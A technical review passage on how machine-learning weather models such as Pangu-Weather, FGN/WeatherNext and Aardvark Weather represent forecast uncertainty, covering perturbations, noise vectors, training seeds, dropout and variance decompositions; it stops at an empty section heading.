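In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether an AI model reproduces the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow very fast, mainly in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales. This effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, because each further reduction of the starting error gains less time. They compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model, on one start date in June 2021. They ran five forecasts with each model from perturbed analyses and measured spread by the variance of the wind at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream.

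In one test, the perturbations were as large as ECMWF's estimate of the error in its analysis. Pangu-Weather's spread fell during the first day and then grew at a fairly realistic rate. After three days its variance was about half of ICON's, and the two models' maps of where their own forecasts disagreed were reasonably similar, with a correlation of 0.56.

In the other test the perturbations were a thousand times smaller. ICON's spread grew extremely fast in the first few hours and slowed to the usual rate after about two days. Pangu-Weather behaved almost as it had with the large perturbations, and its variance only tripled in three days. That variance ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's, so its spread in wind speed was about 300 times too small. The correlation between the maps was about 0.05.

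The two researchers extended the tiny-perturbation test to six learned models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Several showed faster growth at first, but it was not closely connected with rainfall and came mainly from numerical noise, probably due to the limited precision of calculations on GPUs. The fast growth vanished when FourCastNet and NeuralGCM were run on a CPU. This version of FourCastNet uses the same SFNO architecture as the huge ensembles but was trained differently.

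GenCast was the only diffusion model in the test. Selz and Craig gave all five members the same sampling seed, because different seeds would have produced a spread far larger than the tiny perturbations. The perturbations at first grew only slightly faster than normal in GenCast. Selz and Craig attribute this to numerical noise too, but they could not check by running GenCast on an ordinary processor. With the seed fixed, the test measures only how GenCast responds to its starting state. In normal use, its random draws represent unpredictable growth, so a weak response to tiny perturbations does not mean its ensemble has too little spread.

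Selz and Craig suggest that sampling seeds could reproduce the butterfly effect if a stochastic model were trained on physics-based ensembles started from tiny perturbations. The approach would work only for the size of perturbation used in training, and they expect it to have little practical use.

The failure probably matters little for most forecasts today. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their current size. In all the learned models, errors grew at realistic rates from about two days onward. Possible exceptions include heavy storms over continents and tropical cyclones moving into the middle latitudes, where small-scale errors may spread unusually quickly.

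### The network's sensitivity and the atmosphere's

Selz and Craig attribute the problem to the training data. The error in every analysis is about as large as the full-size perturbations, so the data contain no examples of how a tiny difference grows. They add that a perfectly trained deterministic network should give similar forecasts from slightly different initial states, because its task is to predict the average outcome over all the states the analysis might represent.

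This effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that the atmosphere doubles some quantity between one analysis and the next. The true values have variance S, and the analysis adds an independent error of variance N. If both are Gaussian with mean zero, the forecast with the smallest squared error multiplies the analysed value by 2S/(S + N). For a large-scale pattern with S = 99 and N = 1, the factor is 1.98, close to the atmosphere's factor of 2. For a small-scale pattern with S = N = 1, the factor is 1, so a perturbation that would double in the atmosphere does not grow in the network. Even an ideally trained network is therefore least sensitive to perturbations in the patterns that the analysis captures least reliably.

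The network's architecture also affects the spread–skill ratio. When choosing their network, Mahesh and colleagues ran versions with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion weights from the same nine consecutive analyses, so the uncertainty in the starting states was identical and the differences came from the networks. The ratio for temperature at 850 hPa was closest to 1 for the largest version. They suspect that the smaller versions, which compress the weather map more, blur small disturbances before the disturbances can grow.

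Perturbing the input measures how sensitive the network is, and tuning the perturbations can hide how this differs from the atmosphere's sensitivity. Suppose the analysis has a typical error of 1, which the atmosphere triples in two days but the network only doubles. Perturbations of the correct size then give a spread of 2 when 3 is needed. Enlarging them to 1.5 corrects the spread on day two but makes it too large at the start. Differences between retrained copies could also supply the missing spread and so hide the network's weak response.

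Perturbations chosen for fast growth may also reduce accuracy. In *Boosting weather forecast via generative superensemble*, Nai, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the larger errors of ECMWF's ensemble in the first three days to these perturbations. Their system uses a diffusion model to perturb the inputs of deterministic networks, both at the start and during the forecast, while keeping each state similar to those in ERA5. Its ensemble mean was more accurate than ECMWF's, but its spread was smaller.

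The bred vectors in the huge ensembles, like GenCast's sampler, cannot reflect a day with unusually poor observations, because the vectors' size comes from the network's average forecast error. Perturbations from an ensemble of data assimilations can reflect such a day, but they may shrink inside a learned network, as they did for Weyn and colleagues.

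## FGN: a noise vector inside each network and four trained networks

FGN (functional generative network), a weather model from Google DeepMind, combines retrained networks with sampling seeds, whereas the huge ensembles combine retrained networks with perturbed starting states. Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different training seeds, and each produces 14 of the 56 members in a forecast. All members start from the same two analyses, so any difference between them comes from a sampling seed or a training seed. Noise inside each network represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the four networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

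### Thirty-two random numbers per step

Each network takes two weather states, six hours apart, and returns the next one in a single pass. Before each pass, FGN draws 32 new random numbers from a standard Gaussian. A matrix multiplication turns them into another 32 numbers, which adjust all of the network's conditional layer normalisations. A 15-day forecast takes 60 passes.

AIFS ENS also feeds noise into its normalisations, but with separate values for each point of its internal grid. FGN uses the same 32 numbers everywhere, so for a given input the 87 million numbers in its output have only 32 degrees of freedom. This restriction is useful because the training loss scores every location separately. Suppose two neighbouring towns will both be one degree warmer than expected or both one degree colder. A network that sampled each town's temperature independently would have the best possible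 expected score at both, but the variance of their average temperature would be 0.5 instead of 1. A network with one noise vector for the whole globe can't easily vary neighbouring towns independently. FGN's CRPS for regional averages was on average 8.7% better than GenCast's, although its training loss never scored those averages. Some of its maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suspect that slightly more than 32 numbers might remove it.

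The training loss is the fair CRPS with two samples. For samples x₁ and x₂ and an observed value y, it is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Training averages this score over all locations, variables and heights. Both samples come from the same network, so the loss trains each network to match the full distribution of outcomes by itself and never compares one network with another.

### Why the label depends on the training

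The scale and offset in a normalisation layer act as weights, so a new noise vector amounts to a new set of weights. Alet and colleagues write the weights for one step as

θ = θ* + Δε

where θ* is the average set of weights, ε is the noise, and Δ is a matrix that turns the noise into changes in the weights. For example, if a weight has an average of 2 and responds to only one of the random numbers, with a factor of 0.1, a draw of −1.5 changes it to 1.85. Training adjusts both θ* and Δ, and a different training seed leads to a different pair. Both mechanisms therefore run the same architecture with different weights. They deserve different labels because of how training shapes the variation.

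Each network's loss compares two draws, made with different noise vectors, with a real outcome. Spreading the draws further apart lowers the expected loss as long as real outcomes are more spread out than the draws, even with unlimited data. The loss does not set how much the four networks should differ from each other. They differ because the archive and the training procedure do not fully determine the weights, and more data should reduce these differences.

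HyperDM uses nearly the same method as FGN, but it treats the resulting variation as epistemic uncertainty rather than aleatoric. It can do this because its loss never rewards differences between the sets of weights it generates.

Dropout can play either role too. *U-Cast* (2026) trains a weather model with CRPS, using dropout as the only source of noise. The paper attributes the too-small spread of earlier dropout ensembles to losses such as squared error, which do not reward spread. With CRPS, the network learned to represent the range of outcomes through the random dropout patterns, or masks, and it scored better than with noise in the normalisation layers.

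*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) turns dropout into a source of epistemic uncertainty by changing one detail of training. Its model, the successor to the operational version of FGN, keeps the noise vector but has two networks instead of four. During training, the two samples in the loss have different noise vectors but share one dropout mask. If each sample had its own mask, both would be draws from the mixture of all the masks' distributions. The expected loss would then be lowest when the mixture was right, so differences between masks could supply part of the required spread. With a shared mask, the expected loss is the average of the masks' separate expected scores, so it is lowest only when the distribution for every mask is right.

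Suppose the true variance is 4. With separate masks, a network could match it with a variance of 3 from the noise and 1 from differences between masks. With a shared mask, the noise alone has to supply all 4. When the forecast then draws a mask for each member, any remaining difference between masks pushes the total above 4.

The extra spread is useful because, as Rasp and colleagues explain, a network learns to match its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new dates. They found epistemic dropout important for keeping enough spread in a larger model with fewer training seeds. The four networks in FGN can also make up for this shortfall in spread. In both cases, though, nothing in the loss matches the amount of extra spread to the size of the shortfall.

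Training can also blur the distinction. For Pangu-Bayes, Hu and colleagues first learn a distribution over the weights, then train the state perturbations jointly with the forecast network, using a fair CRPS over eight members. If those members also differ in their sampled weights, training can widen the forecast through the weight differences. The model term in the variance split would then include some spread fitted to outcomes.

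### How much the four networks add

In tests on 2023 data, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. The average improvement was 6.5% and the largest was 18%. FGN's spread–skill ratio was very close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast was slightly less well calibrated during the first five to seven days.

Alet and colleagues also tested two smaller versions, each a single network with GenCast's width and depth. One was trained only on single steps. The other also received the full system's multi-step training, which resembles that of AIFS ENS but covers up to eight steps.

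| Version of FGN | Networks | Time step | Multi-step training | Average CRPS gain over GenCast | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 12 hours | No | 2.7% | 9% |
| Small | 1 | 12 hours | Yes | 4% | 11.5% |
| Full | 4 | 6 hours | Yes | 6.5% | 18% |

Multi-step training accounts for the difference between the first two rows. The third row differs from the second in the number of networks, the time step and the size of each network. Each network in the full system has about 180 million weights, compared with GenCast's 57 million. The experiments therefore do not isolate the gain from the four training seeds.

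A further test on tropical cyclones isolated the effect of the time step. A 12-hour version of the full system predicted cyclone tracks less accurately than the 6-hour version, partly because the tracking software works better with shorter steps, but it was still more accurate than GenCast at lead times of two days or more. The test did not separate the effect of network size from that of the number of networks.

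Alet and colleagues do not split the variance into within-network and between-network parts either, although 14 members per network would be enough to do so. With four networks, the estimated between-network variance for a single forecast would have a standard error of about 80% of the true value, but averaging the estimates over a year of dates would make the result more precise.

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of extra networks. The model has three networks of 69 million weights each and uses dropout as the source of noise and CRPS as the loss. CRPS was 0.8% worse with one network instead of three, 2.8% worse without multi-step training, and 5.2% worse with the network reduced to 21 million weights. The three networks share the first two of their three training stages, so training them independently would probably give a gain larger than 0.8%. Even so, the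 larger effect of network size suggests that much of FGN's last 2.5 percentage points could come from its larger networks.

Varying the training seed also covers only part of the uncertainty that comes from limited data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes randomness in the training procedure from chance in which data were available. Its experiments measure the effect of the available data by retraining whole ensembles on resampled copies of the dataset. FGN's four networks all learn from the same archive, so their differences reflect only randomness in the training procedure.

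### A training seed that failed

During validation, one of the networks trained for FGN produced several unstable forecasts. Alet and colleagues noticed the problem in the forecasts' average power spectra, which show how much variation a map has at each spatial scale. They discarded the network, trained another from a different seed and confirmed that the new one behaved normally.

The episode supports van Leeuwen and colleagues' objection to giving all trained networks equal weight. The developers effectively gave this network a weight of zero by discarding it. Had they kept it, a quarter of the ensemble would have come from a network they had good reason to distrust, and a variance split would have counted its errors as epistemic uncertainty. Rarer failures are harder to catch. For example, roughly 0.1% of forecasts from the small version without multi-step training had become unstable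 by day 15. The researchers found no unstable forecasts in the versions with multi-step training.

### Why each member keeps its network

FGN redraws the noise at every step, but each member keeps the same network for the whole forecast. This matters because an error that repeats grows faster than errors that vary independently. Suppose the total error after T steps is simply the sum of the errors made at each step, e₁ + … + e_T. If every error is a fresh draw with mean zero and variance a, the cross terms average to zero and

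Var(e₁ + … + e_T) = aT

If a network instead makes the same error e at every step, and e has variance b across networks, the total error is Te and

Var(Te) = bT²

The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.1, with FGN's six-hour steps.

| Step | Lead time | Variance from redrawn errors | Variance from a fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 days | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 days | 40 | 160 |

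The variance from the fixed error starts at a tenth of that from the independent errors, equals it at step a/b = 10 and is four times as large by step 40. If each member switched to a newly drawn network at every step, the network errors would also be independent, and their variance at step 40 would be only 0.1 × 40 = 4 instead of 160.

More noise cannot replace the fixed error at every lead time. In the example, the total variance is 1.1 at step 1, 20 at step 10 and 200 at step 40. Redrawn noise with a variance of 2 per step gives 2, 20 and 80 at the same steps, so it matches the total only at step 10. FGN's multi-step training scores only the first eight steps, or two days, so it could not correct a shortfall that appears later.

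In a real forecast, earlier errors also grow. In Sonny-ENS, for instance, the spread in 500 hPa geopotential near 50°N became 4.2 times larger between 12 hours and three days. If every step multiplies existing errors by a factor g greater than 1, the early errors dominate, and the variance from the fixed error divided by the variance from redrawn errors levels off at

(b/a) × (g + 1)/(g − 1)

With growth of 10% per step, the limit is 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. At step 40, the fixed error then contributes about twice as much as the redrawn ones, instead of four times as much. A network's error also changes with the weather, so it is only partly persistent. Both effects make persistence less important than in the simple sum, though it still matters.

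In WeatherNext 3's predictions for weather stations, an individual ensemble member tends to be warmer or colder than the ensemble mean over the whole globe, and this bias jumps every six hours because the model draws a new noise vector. The dropout masks, one of the model's two sources of epistemic spread, also change at each step. The other source, the choice of network, stays fixed for the whole forecast.

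### A controlled test in the Lorenz 1996 system

Weather models are too complicated for a clean test of these ideas, so researchers often use the Lorenz 1996 system, a small set of equations that behaves somewhat like the weather around a circle of latitude. *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models* (Mansfield and Christensen, 2026) uses a version in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. One time unit corresponds to about five days.

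The forecast model contains only the slow variables. A small Bayesian neural network, trained on 800 examples, takes the value of one slow variable and predicts the combined effect of the fast variables around it. Many fast states are compatible with the same slow value, so the network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. The network also has a probability distribution over its weights, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

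The two researchers ran three ensembles of 50 members from each of 100 starting states. The aleatoric ensemble kept the weights at their average values and drew random outputs. The epistemic ensemble drew random weights and used the mean output. The third ensemble drew both weights and outputs at random.

When all draws were independent from step to step, every ensemble had too little spread. The researchers then made the noise persist, with a correlation of 0.985 between consecutive steps, so it faded over about a third of a time unit, or 1.7 days. In the simple sum, this correlation makes the variance grow about 130 times faster in the long run than it would with independent noise of the same size. Persistence brought the spread of the aleatoric and combined ensembles close to their errors, but the epistemic ensemble still had too little spread. The combined ensemble had almost exactly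 the same spread as the aleatoric one, and Mansfield and Christensen conclude that epistemic uncertainty is small enough to ignore on weather time scales.

This conclusion may not apply to FGN. In the weather experiments, the epistemic draws changed at every step or faded within a couple of days, while FGN keeps each network for 15 days. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is also questionable, because more training data did not significantly reduce it. Mansfield and Christensen report that their approximate method gave a larger epistemic variance than a more direct one, so the approximation may account for part of the estimate.

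Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, tested parameters that stay fixed during a forecast. They replaced the fast variables with a cubic polynomial, and each ensemble member used its own draw of the polynomial's coefficients. These draws added almost no spread for about three time units, or 15 days, until chaos had amplified the differences. The result favours Mansfield and Christensen's conclusion, but the polynomial has only four coefficients, and the training data determined them very precisely. An archive of a few decades constrains the 180 million weights of a weather network far less.

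As in the other study, noise that persisted over time made the spread grow faster early on and gave better calibration than independent noise. It did not increase the eventual spread, which is limited by the system's natural variability.

Kühbacher and colleagues also combined 20 perturbations of each starting state with 20 draws of the model's randomness. They separated the variance into a part from each source and an interaction, which soon became the largest part. The interaction grows because chaos makes all 400 forecasts unrelated at long lead times. Averages over 20 unrelated forecasts have only a twentieth of the variance of single forecasts, so each source appears to explain about 5%. The remaining 90% or so is interaction, which cannot be attributed to either source alone.

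### Fixed weights over longer periods

In a second set of experiments, Mansfield and Christensen kept each member's weights fixed throughout runs of 1,000 time units, or about 14 years. The Lorenz system alternates between a pattern with one wave around the circle and a pattern with two. They measured the share of time each member spent in the one-wave pattern. The full system spends 38% of its time in that pattern.

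Such a long-term average divides the summed error by T, and so divides its variance by T². By the persistence argument, the variance from redrawn errors should then become a/T, while the variance from a fixed error should stay at b. As predicted, the aleatoric ensemble in the experiments was already narrower than the epistemic one after 200 time units and narrower still by 1,000, while the epistemic spread hardly changed. By then the aleatoric ensemble was overconfident, and most of its members spent too little time in the one-wave pattern.

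The ensemble with fixed random weights covered the true value, but some of its members stayed in one pattern for unrealistically long periods. Adding persistent noise helped them switch patterns. When the researchers changed the strength of the system's external forcing without retraining the network, the aleatoric ensemble again missed the true value, most clearly for weaker forcing. Varying the weights made the ensemble wide enough to include it.

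They also showed that observations can reduce this uncertainty. They kept only the six sets of weights whose results after 200 time units were close to the truth. Over the full 1,000 units, these six gave a much narrower range centred on the true value. This check is not independent, because the full run includes the first 200 units, but the same six sets also came closer to the truth under the changed forcing. Selecting weights this way could not narrow the aleatoric ensemble, because its members all share the same weights.

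### WeatherNext 2 in 2026

Google offers FGN as WeatherNext 2, with 64 members. Cheon scored archived FGN forecasts for 2022 against ERA5 and found that their CRPS was 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS, which scored 2.2% better than the operational GenCast. Together these figures imply that FGN was about 8% better than GenCast on seven main variables from day 1 to day 10, consistent with the 6.5% that Alet and colleagues found on a wider set. However, FGN's developers had used 2022 to choose their design, so its score for that year may slightly overstate its skill.

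Rasp and colleagues compared the operational systems from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Measured against weather station observations, WeatherNext 2 was about as accurate as version 2 of AIFS ENS on temperature and slightly more accurate on wind. The comparison probably favours AIFS ENS a little, because it had been trained on data from ECMWF's forecasting system after its May 2026 upgrade and WeatherNext 2 had not.

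In tests on 2024 data, WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5% for upper-level variables, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. But its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size tended to have less spread relative to their errors than WeatherNext 2's. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network overfits the cyclone data.

The smaller number of networks is another possible cause. Pooling only a few networks understates the between-model variance. On average, an ensemble from four networks contains 75% of that variance, and one from two networks contains 50%. Epistemic dropout may make up for the loss, but Rasp and colleagues do not report a test that separates the two effects.

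*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) evaluated FGN on rainfall over Africa. It applied the same statistical correction to several models, using past forecasts and observations to turn each model's output into a calibrated distribution. After this correction, the deterministic network GraphCast scored about as well as FGN overall, although FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. Past errors reflect noise in the outcome, errors in the starting state and errors in the network, so a correction based on them can supply much of the spread that a single forecast lacks. FGN's advantage at longer lead times suggests that its ensemble adds information that the correction cannot recover from one forecast. Some evaluation years overlap with the period used to fine-tune the networks, so the scores may overstate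 how well the networks would do on new dates.

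## Aardvark Weather: observation noise and dropout in one nested ensemble

Every member of an FGN forecast starts from the same two analyses, so the ensemble does not separately represent errors in them. Aardvark Weather makes its own analysis. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first system to go from raw observations to a forecast without input from a conventional weather model at prediction time. The original Aardvark is deterministic, but Almeida and colleagues added one source of noise to the part that processes the observations and another to the part that makes the forecast, which let them divide the ensemble's spread between the two parts.

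### From observations to a forecast

Aardvark consists of three networks. The encoder takes measurements from weather stations, ships, balloons and satellites and produces a gridded estimate of the atmosphere's state. Unlike conventional data assimilation, it does not start from an earlier forecast. The processor advances this state by 24 hours, then repeats the step on its own output up to day 10. The decoder turns the gridded forecast into temperature and wind at weather stations. The system runs on a coarse grid of about 1.5 degrees and uses only about 8% of the observations available to conventional forecasting centres.

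Almeida and colleagues made the encoder random in much the same way as AIFS ENS, by letting Gaussian noise adjust the encoder's layer normalisations. In simplified form, the analysis becomes

z₀ = μ(x) + σ(x) a

where x stands for the observations, μ(x) is the deterministic analysis and a is the noise. The amplitude σ(x) depends on the observations, so the encoder can learn to add more noise where they are sparse or poor. Training produces seven noisy analyses for each date and compares them with ERA5, using the fair CRPS.

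The processor uses Monte Carlo dropout, which sets 5% of its internal values to zero at random. Each member draws a new dropout mask at every daily step. The decoder has no noise of its own. Almeida and colleagues tried dropout rates of 5%, 10% and 20% and chose the one with the best spread–skill ratio. They then fine-tuned the processor with dropout switched on, again with the fair CRPS over seven members. Finally, they trained the encoder and processor together on whole ten-day forecasts.

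### How the variance divides

The ensemble combines seven encoder draws with seven processor runs each, for 49 members. Write yᵢⱼ for run j from encoder draw i, ȳᵢ for the mean of the seven runs from that draw, and ȳ for the mean of all 49. With M = 7 draws and N = 7 runs per draw, the two estimates are

U_drop = Σ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (M(N − 1))

U_enc = Σ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (M − 1) − U_drop / N

The dropout term measures the spread among runs that share an analysis. The encoder term measures the spread among the seven group means, minus the part that comes from averaging only seven runs in each group. This split is the variance form of a decomposition that Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

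The correction matters a lot here because most of the variance comes from dropout. If the true variances are 13 for the encoder and 87 for dropout, the variance of the group means is 13 + 87/7, or about 25, nearly twice the encoder's real contribution. With only seven draws, the corrected estimate for one place and date also has a standard error of about 15, which is larger than the encoder variance being estimated, so only averages over many places and dates are informative.

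The table gives the averages over six main variables for 2018, a year that Almeida and colleagues kept out of training.

| | Analysis | Day 1 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder share of variance | 100% | 13% | 4% |
| Dropout share of variance | 0% | 87% | 96% |
| Spread–skill ratio | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.93 |

The analysis ensemble is badly overconfident, most of all for 500 hPa geopotential, where the spread-to-error ratio is 0.43. From day 1, when dropout begins to contribute, the total spread is close to the error. Rank histograms, which count how often the real outcome falls above or below each member, are nearly flat on the grid. The ensemble is somewhat overconfident at weather stations, which is unsurprising because the decoder adds no spread.

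ECMWF's physics-based ensemble is still clearly better than Aardvark. Before the final joint training, Aardvark's CRPS was 80% worse at day 1 and 18–36% worse at day 10. Joint training lowered the CRPS by 2.5% at day 1 and 8% at day 10, which would leave gaps of roughly 75% and 10–25%. Almeida and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the original Aardvark's coarse grid and few observations. The encoder receives no aircraft data, for instance, and the gap is largest for pressure and geopotential, which aircraft and balloon measurements help constrain in operational systems.

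### Why the shares are bounds

The encoder's small contribution at day 1 is surprising because uncertainty in the starting state dominates conventional ensembles at that range. Almeida and colleagues therefore treat the encoder's share as a lower bound on the observations' contribution and dropout's share as an upper bound on model uncertainty.

One reason is that the encoder's noise is too small. A spread–skill ratio of 0.60 means that the variance of the analysis ensemble is only about 36% of its squared error. If the encoder's contribution at day 1 is too small by the same factor, it should be about 36 instead of 13. Dropout contributes 87, so the encoder's share would be 29%. In a control run, the encoder's share at day 1 rose from 14% to 25%. Either figure would roughly double the encoder's share, but dropout would still account for most of the variance.

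The order of the calculation also favours dropout. Suppose a forecast depends on encoder noise a and dropout noise w as

y = a + w + aw

where a and w are independent standard normal variables. The terms a, w and aw each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the total variance is 3. The product aw is an interaction, since the effect of one source depends on the value of the other.

Almeida and colleagues fix the encoder noise first and vary the dropout masks inside each group. For a fixed encoder draw a, the forecast is a + (1 + a)w, which has mean a and variance (1 + a)². Across encoder draws, the means have a variance of 1 and the inner variance averages 1 + 1 = 2, so 1 is attributed to the encoder and 2 to dropout. Reversing the order attributes 2 to the encoder and 1 to dropout. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the variance from the interaction is counted under whichever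 source varies inside the groups.

A crossed design would avoid this choice by using the same seven dropout mask sequences for every encoder draw. Comparing the rows and columns of the resulting 7 × 7 table would give separate estimates for the encoder, dropout and their interaction. The existing ensemble draws new masks for every member, so it cannot separate the interaction from dropout.

Training also only loosely determines how much spread each source supplies. From day 1 onward, the joint loss scores only the total forecast distribution, so one source can supply spread in place of the other. Only the analysis score constrains the encoder's noise by itself, and it does so weakly. Joint training improved the forecast CRPS at every day but lowered the analysis's spread–skill ratio from 0.76 to 0.60 and made the analysis's CRPS 5% worse.

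An earlier poster by three of the same researchers, Almeida, Otero and Ma, found instead that encoder noise dominated the spread. *Towards Disentangling Predictive Uncertainty in End-to-End AI Weather Forecasts* (April 2026) used five encoder draws and five dropout runs, and measured each source by switching off the other. The difference in training probably matters more than these sampling and measurement choices. In the poster, the researchers trained the encoder with CRPS but the processor with squared error, which does not reward spread from dropout. In the later system, they trained both with CRPS, and dropout became the larger source. The atmosphere and the observing network were the same in both experiments, so the shares reflect how the researchers trained the system at least as much as where forecast errors come from.

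The poster also reports that the combined spread was about 82% of the sum of the two separate spreads, and presents this as a sign that the sources overlap. But two equal and independent sources would also have a combined spread below the sum, at only 71% of it.

### Withholding a satellite instrument

Almeida and colleagues tested their interpretation by removing observations. If the encoder's variance represents uncertainty from the observations, it should rise when some are missing, while the dropout variance should stay the same. They removed IASI, an infrared satellite instrument that measures temperature and humidity at different heights and influences Aardvark's forecasts more than any other source. They set all of IASI's contribution to zero because the encoder already uses zeros to represent gaps in satellite coverage. They then repeated the forecasts from 24 start dates with the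 same random draws as before, so any difference came from the missing data.

The encoder's variance rose by 66–84% at days 1 to 4, and the dropout variance changed by at most about 10%. In an earlier version of the system, with separately trained parts, the encoder's variance rose by 96–111% at days 1 to 3, and the increase fell to 5% by day 10. Removing the weather balloon data, the least influential source in that version, changed every component of the variance by less than 1%.

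This is an advantage over GenCast and FGN, which cannot widen their forecasts after a satellite failure. Forecasting centres could also use Aardvark's encoder to estimate, in a few hours on one GPU, how much each instrument contributes to confidence in a forecast. The conventional method requires rerunning data assimilation and forecasts for months of dates.

The separation is less clean than the percentages make it look. If the total variance at day 1 is 100, with 13 from the encoder and 87 from dropout, the encoder's increase adds about 9 to 11, while a 10% change in dropout variance would add or remove about 9. In the earlier version, dropout variance changed most at day 2, when it fell by 8% and cancelled part of the encoder's increase. The whole ensemble may therefore widen very little after losing its most useful instrument.

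How much the spread should widen depends on how much less accurate the forecasts become. If removing IASI doubled the squared error of the analysis, for example, the encoder variance should roughly double too. Comparing the two increases would be a stronger test than checking which part of the variance responds. However, the encoder's training data include ordinary gaps between satellite passes but may not include the global loss of a whole instrument.

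The test supports the label given to the encoder's variance better than the label given to the variance from dropout. Any source of noise in the processor would respond weakly to missing observations, because the observations enter only through the encoder. If the processor replaced dropout with injected noise, as in AIFS ENS, it would probably pass the same test, and nobody would conclude that the noise measured uncertainty about the weights.

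### Does dropout measure model uncertainty?

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) shows that it can also be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, where applying random masks approximates sampling from the distribution of weights that fit the data.

A proper distribution over weights narrows as evidence accumulates, but a dropout distribution with a fixed dropout rate need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that copying every example in a dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises the average loss over the examples and copying all of them does not change that average. A Bayesian calculation that treated the copies as independent observations would produce a much narrower distribution.

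Suppose a network with a single weight should always output 10 and is trained on squared error with a dropout rate of 5%. Dropout forces the output to 0 in 5% of runs, so training minimizes the error by making it 10 in the rest. The outputs then have a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75. Both values are the same whether the network trains on ten examples or ten million.

A large network can spread information across many units, so losing a few changes the output much less. Genuinely new examples can also change the weights, and with them the dropout variance. Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", but it shows that the size of the spread need not depend on the amount of evidence. A variant called concrete dropout learns the dropout rate from the data, which improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how close it comes to exact inference. Almeida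 and colleagues instead chose their rate by its spread–skill ratio, which fits the rate to the total forecast error, whatever the cause.

Dropout may also fail to show where a network lacks data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* using a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the variance from dropout stayed roughly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a region without data but was no less confident there.

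When they combined dropout networks trained from different seeds, the uncertainty rose in the gap, because the networks' predictions were similar near the data and diverged away from it. Varying the dropout masks alone had not produced this rise. The networks were very small and used only one dropout rate, and the three researchers say the method should not be rejected without further experiments. Still, the result agrees with the CT test of HyperDM, in which dropout missed the metal implants that separately trained networks flagged.

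Aardvark's processor learned to use dropout under CRPS, which rewards spread just as it does for FGN's noise vector. Aardvark has no other source of noise after the analysis, so the dropout masks have to represent anything unpredictable in the next day's weather, such as the effect of small storms that the coarse grid cannot represent. Unlimited training data would remove uncertainty about the weights but not this part of the dropout variance, which is a strong reason to doubt that 87% of the uncertainty at day 1 is epistemic.

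The dropout variance may include too much, for the reasons above, but it can also miss errors that hardly change from one mask to another, like those in the gap in the toy experiment. It is therefore not a true upper bound on model uncertainty, and it is safer to read it as an upper bound on the effect of the masks.

The masks also change at every daily step, while a network with the wrong weights repeats its errors throughout the forecast. Almeida and colleagues compare their dropout to the random changes that physics-based ensembles make to their equations, and suggest keeping one mask per member to see how the changes accumulate. This would test how the dropout variance grows at later days, but it could not explain the large share at day 1, which involves only one step. Almeida and colleagues also expect an ensemble of separately trained processors to measure model uncertainty better,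 though training it would take more compute.

### Adding dropout to a finished model

Almeida and colleagues trained their processor to work with dropout. Switching dropout on in a finished weather model would be much simpler. Thorbensen (2025) tried this with Microsoft's Aurora in *Monte Carlo Dropout for Weather Forecasting*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University. The ensembles had three, five or eight members and dropout rates of 5%, 10% or 15%. Their spread–skill ratios for near-surface temperature and wind ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so all were extremely overconfident.

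The experiment is weak evidence about dropout in general because its design kept the spread small. After each step, Thorbensen averaged the members and gave them all that average as their next input, so differences between members could not build up. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, then after 25 steps, members that continue from their own states have five times as much spread as members that restart from a common state each time, even without any chaotic growth.

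Aurora's training had also used DropPath, which randomly skips whole blocks of the network, instead of ordinary dropout, which skips single values. Thorbensen considers this mismatch a likely cause of the poor results and proposes repeating the test with DropPath.

The most serious problem is the baseline, the model run without dropout. Its temperature forecasts had a typical error of 13 °C and almost no correlation with the observed departures from normal. Aurora is far more accurate in published tests, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The forecasts also covered only five start days in January 2022. The thesis is a useful warning about adding dropout after training, but its ratios should not count as a measurement of Aurora's uncertainty.

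### A Bayesian model with learned weight distributions

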